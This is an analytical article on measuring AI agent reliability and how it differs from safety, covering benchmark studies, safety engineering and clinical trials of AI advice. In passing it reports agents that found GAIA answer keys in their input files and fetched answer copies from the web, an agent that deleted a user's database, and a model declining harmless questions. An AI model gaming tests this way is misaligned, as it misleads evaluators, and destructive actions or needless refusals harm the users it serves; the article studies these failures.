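Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They took similar kinds of action on different runs but in a different order, which the researchers call a "what but not when" pattern. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

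Predictability improved, but unevenly. On average, newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, particularly for the Claude models, though most agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Newer models' confidence scores also separated successes from failures better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a discrimination score of 0.77, while the much more accurate Gemini 3.5 Flash has 0.57, barely better than chance. If a company wanted staff to check only the doubtful answers, the newer model would leave fewer errors to find, but its confidence scores would be less help in choosing which answers to check.

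Robustness depended heavily on the type of change. Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, although one kept only 62% of its GAIA accuracy when tools failed. When GAIA questions were reworded, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy from rewording. The researchers think this is because τ-bench's airline tasks permit only a short list of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start a completely different web search.

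The good results on tool faults are partly due to a mild test. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing an error to the agent. With 20% of calls failing initially, an error reaches the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent making 20 calls in a task would have about a 35% chance of encountering an error. The results are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a long outage, such as an airline's booking system being down for an hour.

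The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that these metrics could have given early warning of several well-known failures, including Replit's deleted database and New York's chatbot. They expect that a calibration test would have exposed the chatbot's overconfidence and that repeated runs would have shown it giving different people different answers. This is plausible, but nobody had run the metrics on either system, and it is much easier to identify the right test after a failure.

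### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main finding is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. The next table compares older and newer models, using data from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, the page for GPT-5.5 and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Models | Test | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
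| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.74 → 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.72 → 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by between 10 and 33 percentage points, while reliability rose by between 0.04 and 0.14. These gains are not directly comparable, even though both scales run from 0 to 1. Accuracy is a share of tasks, while the reliability score is an average of quite different quantities, several of which were already close to 1 and had little room to rise. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, and reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

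One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the gap to a perfect score each new model closed. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash on τ-bench, the accuracy shortfall fell by 53%, from 41.0 to 19.2 points, and the reliability shortfall fell by 50%, from 0.28 to 0.14. For the GPT models, the accuracy shortfall fell by 48% and the reliability shortfall by 42%. The lag is much clearer on GAIA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy shortfall was half that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its reliability shortfall was only about 18% smaller. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy in all five rows, but the difference is sometimes small on customer service.

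Part of the reliability gain also comes from counting the accuracy gain twice. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a predictability score of 0.59 at 50% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy, although its confidence is no more informative. The composite therefore overstates how well the agent can judge whether it is right.

Across the 15 agents, the more accurate ones tend to be more reliable. The correlation between the tracker's accuracy and reliability figures is about 0.92, or 0.76 on GAIA alone. There are exceptions, such as an agent that got only 25.7% of the GAIA questions right but scored 0.82 for reliability, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 76.2% right. An agent can earn a high score by failing the same tasks every time, as long as it can tell to some degree that it is failing. The score measures only how orderly an agent's behaviour is at its own level of accuracy,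 so a buyer can't judge from it whether the agent is good enough to use.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that AI systems have generally become more reliable. It draws on a wide range of research, so it is better evidence of the overall direction than two benchmarks are. Reliability also rose in every row of the table of Princeton figures. Those figures support the narrower claim that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy up to spring 2026, especially on open-ended tasks. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

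Future studies could avoid the problem of scale by comparing accuracy on one run with pass^5, since both are shares of the same tasks.

### A corrected formula and closed leaks

The first version of the study calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. Its formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* sets out, divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1. It used the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a larger population and is slightly bigger than the variance of the runs themselves. For a task with four successes in five runs, this gave 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, and the software raised negative scores to 0.

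Every task with mixed results therefore scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded four times or only once. The metric had become the share of tasks on which every attempt had the same outcome, which is useful but not what the researchers intended to measure. Four readers noticed the mistake independently.

Changing the type of variance would not have been enough, because dividing the ordinary variance p(1 − p) by p(1 − p) gives 1, which again produces a score of 0. The new formula also changes the divisor to 0.25, the largest variance any task can have. This produces a smooth scale but ties the metric to accuracy, because the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks cannot be lower than the same formula applied to the agent's overall accuracy.

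| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. For outcome consistency, that is roughly true of an agent with middling accuracy, which can score anywhere from near 0 to 1, but not of an agent that is right 99% of the time. The table also quantifies the argument that perfect accuracy makes reliability redundant. The argument is nearly correct at 99% accuracy but weak at 80%, which is about what the best agents in the study achieved.

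The team also found that agents could access the answers to the GAIA benchmark. Each task's input file, in a folder the agent could open, contained the correct answer. File paths included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell that it was taking a well-known test. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked the common websites that hosted copies.

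These leaks could have distorted reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up an answer is likely to be right on every run. Bugs can also raise measured consistency. A missing piece of software had made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, and a task that an agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

Faulty answer keys mostly affected predictability, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. On the original 50 airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% and its predictability score was 0.56. On the 26 verified tasks, these were 71.8% and 0.78.

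### What the study leaves out

The study used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do. Its τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, a small number even for airline customer service, so a single task that goes from always failed to always solved raises accuracy by almost four points. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. It ran models at a temperature of zero, which removes one source of variation, so users who need a higher temperature for better accuracy may see less consistency than the study reports.

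The bigger gap is in which models were tested. The tracker covers the same 15 models as the paper, and the newest are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. It leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, which the team had not yet tested, as well as the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Reliability may still lag behind accuracy in these models, but the Princeton data can't show whether it does.

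### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested those newer models on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front are not steaming. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in names, order or layout, and sometimes have different answers.

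The researchers at Google ran every question six times on each of 18 models. Their main measure is the chance that an agent would succeed on four out of four runs on each of the four questions in a family, or 16 runs in total. This is very strict. A single failure in a family's 24 runs lowers its score from 1 to one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs on that question avoid the failure.

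The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single run, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The table shows results for six of the 18 models.

| Model | One run | Four runs of one question, all correct | Sixteen runs across a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
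| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues emphasise the large drop between the first and last columns. Some drop is inevitable, because a model fails a family if it gets even one of the 16 questions wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have scored about 70% in the last column, far below its actual 92.4%.

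The middle column is more revealing because it shows how much results varied between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same when it had to succeed four times as when it had to succeed once, so its results hardly varied. Nearly all of its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost 16 points when it had to succeed four times, which shows that many of its results were partly luck. Averaged over the 18 models, consistent failures and varying results each caused about half of the shortfall.

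On this test, more accurate models were also more reliable, with few exceptions. Ranking the 18 models by the strict measure instead of single-run accuracy swaps only two pairs of neighbours. But single-run accuracy can understate how much models differ in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one run and by 29 on the strict measure. Some of that gap comes from Opus declining harmless questions, which the researchers count as failures. Without refusals and technical failures, its score would be 67.4%.

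A model's price tier is a less dependable guide to its reliability. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% on the strict measure and its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, though the margins of error overlap.

The results overstate how often people will see such mistakes. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it, so the test is made up of known weak spots. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the selection is less biased against them. People also get some of the questions wrong. Four people tried one question from each family and were right 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. Someone who made independent mistakes at that rate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody tested people on repeated runs, so there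 is no human score to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

Visual mistakes, such as misjudging positions or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions. A person checking an AI system's work may therefore overlook its most likely errors, because they occur on tasks that seem too easy to check.

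Reasoning effort also changes how reliable a single model is. Between the highest effort setting and the low one, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on one run fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its strict score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that uses the low setting to save money might see little change in an ordinary accuracy test and still get noticeably less consistent work.

In 61% to 85% of the question families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed only one of the four questions and solved the other three on every run. Passing one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass another. Different models often failed the same version, so a second model may not catch the first one's mistakes. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and rarely failed the other three.

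### Are the remaining errors scattered or systematic?

A model that fails less often may still fail in a less predictable way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, such as always choosing the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call the share of error due to variance the model's incoherence. At an incoherence of 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes cancel out on average.

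If a model picks the wrong answer to a two-option question with probability e, its total squared error is 2e. The bias part is 2e², which leaves 2e(1 − e) for variance. Incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is therefore 1 − e. A model that is wrong every time has an incoherence of 0, one that is wrong half the time has 0.5, and one that is wrong on one run in ten has 0.9. On a single question like this one, higher incoherence means the model is wrong less often, so a higher figure doesn't mean that a model is less reliable.

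The researchers mainly used a version of this formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, and found similar patterns with squared error. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the runs of each question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate.

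This is evidence about how errors build up over long tasks, but it doesn't prove that length causes the incoherence. A run may be long because the model took a wrong turn early and had to recover. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly. Combining several answers also lowered it, as expected, because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

To study the effect of size, researchers compared versions of the open model Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions made fewer errors, and the improvement was fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more systematic as the models grew. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

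Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They are extrapolating a long way from models well behind today's leaders, and the results for GPT-6.2 Astra point the other way on easy questions, where almost all its remaining failures repeat. The two findings are compatible if the consistency of a model's errors depends on how hard the question is. As a model improves, it may go from always getting a given question wrong to sometimes getting it wrong to always getting it right, while its inconsistent errors shift to harder tasks.

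A company that adopts a better model can automate its old tasks more safely, but it will also be tempted to automate new ones where results still vary. If an airline switched to a better AI agent and used it only for the same simple refunds, it would probably see fewer and more repeatable mistakes, which its staff could find and fix. If it also let the new agent rebook whole tour groups after a cancelled flight, it could have as many unpredictable failures as before.

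## How unreliability differs from safety-critical failure

When an airline's agent books a tour group on the wrong flight, the passengers are annoyed and the airline loses money, but nobody is in danger. If drug pump software sets the wrong dose, a patient could die. A reliability test that only counts mistakes would score the two systems the same if they made mistakes equally often.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment" and list it separately from reliability, which they define as "continuity of correct service". By ISO/IEC's broader definition, which NIST adopts, a safe system should not endanger people's lives or health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A self-driving car that runs a red light and narrowly misses a cyclist is unsafe by this definition, although nothing catastrophic has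 happened. Because the definition includes property, it arguably covers Replit's deleted database too.

A use is safety-critical if a failure can cause death, injury or a comparably serious loss. AI researchers often use "safety" more loosely, for example to describe whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has worked on software in dangerous systems for about 40 years. In a column in Communications of the ACM, she argues that reliability and safety are different properties, so engineers can't use one to measure the other.

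1. Reliability concerns requirements. A reliable component is one that is likely to do what its specification says.
2. Safety concerns hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to a loss, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
3. Whether a component's behaviour creates a hazard depends on the rest of the system and its surroundings, including the people who use it.
4. Requirements can be wrong or incomplete. A component can meet all of them and still help to cause an accident, and it can break one without endangering anybody.

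If these premises are right, a reliable system can be unsafe and a safe one can be unreliable.

Leveson uses a gun to show that safety depends on surroundings. Firing it in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, endangers nobody, but firing it in a crowded mall is extremely dangerous, even though the gun works equally well in both places. The safety of software also depends on where it is used. The inertial reference system that tracked the Ariane 4 rocket's motion was perfectly safe in that rocket. Engineers reused its software in Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. A company changes a language model's surroundings in a similar way when it switches the model from drafting emails to sorting emergency calls.

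*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an accident in which every part did its job. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced some false signals. The software treated these as a sign that the craft had landed, which is what its engineers had been told such signals would mean. It shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

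They also note that operators of dangerous plants have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure, which made the operators "unreliable but safe". At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, operators followed their training and an accident resulted.

Improving either reliability or safety can even damage the other. A navy could reduce accidents on its aircraft carriers by letting only its best pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but it would have trouble training anyone for combat. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell similarly note in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that availability (readiness for correct service) can conflict with safety. A medical chatbot that hands every difficult question to a doctor is less available, but probably safer if a doctor is free to answer.

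The dispute over whether an unsafe system is unreliable is partly about words, because it depends on whether safety counts as a requirement. If it does, a system that endangers people is not performing as required, so it is unreliable by definition. Leveson's counterexample is a chemical plant that very reliably produces chemicals while polluting its surroundings. But that plant would also be unreliable if its requirements included a limit on pollution.

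The practical part of the argument still holds despite this reply, because testing against written requirements can't reveal that one is missing. Leveson, who has examined hundreds of accident reports, says that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that in nearly every report the system's risk assessment had ruled the accident out. This record is impressive, but accident reports don't show how many systems with similar assessments never had an accident.

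The record also comes mainly from conventional software, which usually does what its specification says. Language models often violate even clear requirements, so ordinary unreliability probably accounts for more of the danger in AI systems than it did in the accidents Leveson studied.

### One wrong dose in three places

AI systems can have either property without the other.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
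|---|---|---|
| Reliable | A program that sorts holiday photos by place and almost never makes a mistake | A dose calculator that applies the adult formula exactly as specified, in a children's clinic |
| Unreliable | A warehouse robot that keeps stopping because it mistakes shadows for people | A drug-pump controller that sometimes sets a dose ten times too high |

The robot fails at moving goods several times an hour, but it hurts nobody by standing still. Some systems can't fail so harmlessly. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, points out that a nuclear plant can rely on shutting down, while an aircraft in flight often can't.

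The same wrong output can be harmless or deadly depending on how it is used. Suppose that once in 10,000 requests, a language model gives the dose of a strong painkiller as 10 mg when the right dose is 1 mg.

A novelist uses the model to brainstorm a hospital scene. The wrong dose appears in the published novel, and a nurse who reads it may write to the publisher.

In a clinic, the model suggests the dose to a doctor, who reads it before prescribing. Suppose doctors notice nine of every ten overdoses it suggests. Over a million requests, the model suggests about 100 overdoses, and about 10 patients get one.

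In an automatic controller, software sends the model's number straight to the pump. Over a million requests, about 100 patients get an overdose.

The model is equally reliable in all three places. The hospital could also make the controller much safer without improving the model, by using a pump that blocks any dose above 2 mg. A patient might then wait in pain until a nurse answered the alarm, but would not get ten times the right dose.

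This is why Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think AI coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

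This advice is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots because their developers don't control what people use them for. If the novelist's neighbour asks the brainstorming tool what dose of a medicine to take, the tool is being used as a medical device, even though its code hasn't changed.

### Hazards without a broken part

The car industry standard ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". As Rabanser and colleagues describe it, the standard covers sensor limitations that cause failures even when all components work as designed, and robustness to "unknown unsafe scenarios", which are dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified.

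A car's camera can meet its specification and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The car may then hit the lorry even though its braking software responds correctly to every object the camera reports. A mechanic who inspected the car afterwards would find nothing to repair, and fitting a new camera of the same type would not help. The manufacturer has to discover that the camera fails in these conditions, then add a different kind of sensor or prevent the system from operating in that light.

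AI systems have comparable limits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed advice that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The model flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, but the reviewers didn't consider that reading abnormal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also expanded "FGC", which the clinics use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". A developer who tested the model only on records from sea-level hospitals that use different abbreviations could easily have missed both problems.

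Leveson attributes many such accidents to a controller, human or automatic, having a wrong picture of the thing it controls. A pilot who doesn't know the aircraft is in a stall won't take the action needed to recover. Similarly, the refund agent in the earlier example acted on an outdated policy page, and Replit's agent may have taken empty query results to mean there was no data to lose. Each action would have been reasonable if the picture had been right.

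### Safety as a part of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues take the opposing view that safety is one dimension of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. They argue that every safety-critical industry ties reliability to the consequences of failure. An engineer who asks how often a component fails also asks how bad the failure would be. They use "safety" narrowly, for keeping harm within bounds when an agent fails. Their safety score is 1 minus the risk score described earlier:

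safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation).

If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts toward the safety score. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, and three quarters of these violations have low severity (0.25) and the rest have high severity (1). The average severity is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.44, so the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or about 0.98.

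Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall average, and one of their examples shows why. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time gets a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.85, even though no hospital would tolerate that safety record. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't offset any decline in it.

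In practice, this brings them close to Leveson. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user wants. The main remaining difference is in how the two approaches handle hazards that nobody has listed. In their airline tests, a language model looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and attempts to get round company policy. An agent that harmed a customer in some other way would have scored perfectly. Leveson's approach starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the rules, so it is more likely to find a missing rule. However, it doesn't produce a number for comparing 15 models.

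### A clinical study that grades errors by severity

Some of the most careful measurements of how much harm AI errors could do come from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) began with written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians changed details to protect patients' privacy and selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They also prepared ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

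Eight language models then proposed good and bad things a doctor might do in each case. Physicians condensed these into 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out | Severe, moderate or mild |
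| 6, 5 or 4 | Uncertain | Neither | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it | Mild, moderate or severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it dropped to the next level down.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue taking the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction that included unstable blood pressure. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her preventive medicines and then a slower infusion. The researchers present this as the weaker answer.

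Across 20 language models and 4 AI tools made for clinicians, the share of cases in which the advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a vital test. Omissions are hard to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete.

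Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. A medical adviser therefore can't fail safely by staying silent, the way a warehouse robot can by standing still. Making a model refuse more medical questions may reduce its errors but leave patients worse off.

These percentages don't predict how many patients would be harmed. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to have asked a specialist, and the scoring treats the AI's answer as a complete plan that someone follows blindly. The automatic grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

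The ranking of systems also depends on how much more heavily a severe error is weighted than a mild one. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24 in their main score, while Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio of 1:2:4. If one system makes 12 mild errors and another makes a single severe one, the first is rated more harmful under the 1:2:4 weights, by 12 points to 4, but the second is rated more harmful under the 1:8:24 weights, by 24 points to 12. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models. That is a sensible way to get a stable leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a patient would accept 24 mild errors to avoid a severe one.

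Using AI to grade harm adds another uncertainty. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the automatic grader agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the grader only had to match each answer to actions whose severity physicians had already decided. When AI judges assign the scores themselves, they can disagree widely. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an experiment by Nasser in which agreement between different models' absolute scores was about 0.04, close to chance. Rabanser and colleagues let a language model judge severity, so their safety scores are probably less trustworthy than their counts of successful tasks.

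### What testing can prove

Older industries set a separate limit for each level of harm. Aviation sorts failures into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment in industry, defines Safety Integrity Levels (SIL), which demand lower failure probabilities and more rigorous development as the consequences get worse. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the strictest level, SIL 4, covers dangerous failure probabilities from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 per demand. (Rabanser and colleagues give only the lower figure.)

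It takes a great many tests to show that a system meets such a limit. If each trial independently fails with probability θ, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, as with the refund requests earlier. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below θ, an assessor needs enough clean trials that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

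Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) ≤ −3.0. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so n must be at least about 3/θ. Equivalently, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Limit to prove | Trials needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets aviation's target, because it would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and the count would start again after any change that might affect safety.

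A computer can run 30,000 trials of an AI system in parallel, but the test is still hard to pass. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 trials, which is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. After one failure, the assessor needs about 47,000 trials in total. If the grader misses half of the dangerous failures, the assessor needs twice as many trials, even when the grader records no failures.

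The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent. Wu and colleagues' 1,100 tasks come from only 100 cases, and results on variants of the same case were strongly correlated. With the correlations they report (0.5 to 0.85), the tasks are equivalent to between 116 and 183 independent ones. A system that made no severe errors on the tasks could therefore still make one in roughly 2% of similar cases. The benchmark can distinguish a good medical adviser from a bad one, but it can't show that the good one meets a limit of 1 severe error in 1,000 cases.

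Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones, but they include only the situations their designers thought of. Leveson notes that self-driving cars still had accidents on real roads after developers had run them through billions of simulated cases.

Aviation engineers get around the problem by dividing it up. According to Leveson, they identify the hazards, trace each hazard to components, and give every component a reliability target that would bring the whole aircraft within the limit. They add backup components and change the design after each accident. This works because airliner designs change slowly, so past experience stays relevant.

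Nuclear engineers instead rely on several independent barriers. Suppose a dangerous disturbance happens once in ten years, and each of two safeguards fails one time in 1,000. If the safeguards fail independently, an accident happens about once in 10 million years. If one fault disables both, it happens about once in 10,000 years. Leveson warns that replacing physical devices with software undermines the assumption of independence, and this concern slowed the introduction of computers in nuclear plants.

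Neither method suits AI well. Developers replace models every few months, so a long accident-free record may belong to a model that is no longer in use. Two safeguards that use the same language model are also likely to miss the same problems.

### Proofs and hard limits

Engineers can avoid the need for trials through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input.

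Leveson doubts that proving code correct will make a system safe. A proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, and nobody has a complete mathematical description of a busy road or a hospital ward. Leveson has also studied hundreds of software-related accidents and reports that none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. If so, proving the code correct would have prevented none of them.

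A more modest use of proof looks promising for AI. Rabanser and colleagues suggest wrapping a small component that engineers can verify around an agent that they can't. In the drug pump, for example, an engineer could prove that no command above 2 mg ever reaches the motor, whatever the language model writes, without understanding how the model works. The proof would not show that 2 mg is the right limit for a newborn, so someone who knows about newborns has to set that limit.

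The designers of such limits don't have to foresee every cause of an accident. Dulac and colleagues make this point about lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting all the ways a ship might sink. A hard limit on the dose works equally well against a hallucinated number, a misread decimal point and an error that spreads from another agent. But it doesn't prevent omissions, such as the model failing to suggest a needed blood test, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues.

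### Human review

NIST advises that people may need to intervene where an AI system can't detect or correct its own errors. The protection this gives depends on how many of those errors people catch.

In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for advice. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), 37 of major concern and 78 of minor concern. Clinicians adopted 25 of these recommendations fully and 42 partly. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

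Review therefore stopped 48 of the 115, or 42%. If each further review independently stopped the same share, it would take 13 reviews in a row to bring the rate of harmful advice from 7.8% to below 1 in 10,000.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, 58% against 22%. That comparison may be misleading, because their audit of the major concerns found that in most of them the AI had failed to object to something already in the clinician's notes, rather than proposing something harmful itself. A clinician who keeps a mistaken plan after the AI has endorsed it hasn't exactly been misled. Still, such cases show a weakness in human review, because a reviewer who has made the same mistake as the AI won't catch it.

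People also make many mistakes. The panel found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes, before the AI had given any advice. The AI's advice fully or partly removed a risk in 118 consultations, about twice as often as clinicians adopted harmful advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, another Kenyan study, used written cases instead of real patients. Clinicians scored 3.16 for limiting the extent of possible harm, while all the models scored above 4.25.

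A person who overrules an AI system may introduce an error instead of removing one. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 cases where the AI had raised a red alert about a clinician's notes. They judged 4.2% of the AI's outputs unsafe or somewhat unsafe. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23.2% of cases and followed it only partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6%. The AI had already flagged these cases as problematic, so the clinicians' ordinary work was probably better.

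Wu and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with more highly trained reviewers. Each of 101 American physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but these still scored lower than the plans of many AI systems working alone. When physicians used GPT-5.4, they sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out good suggestions it had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own or the AI's, evidently because the two left out different things.

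Review can also become less effective as a model improves, because people stop looking for errors they rarely see. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases and doctors catch 80% of it, so it gets through in 1% of cases. A better model gives dangerous advice in only 2% of cases, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only 40%. Dangerous advice now gets through in 1.2% of cases, so the hospital is slightly less safe with the more reliable model.

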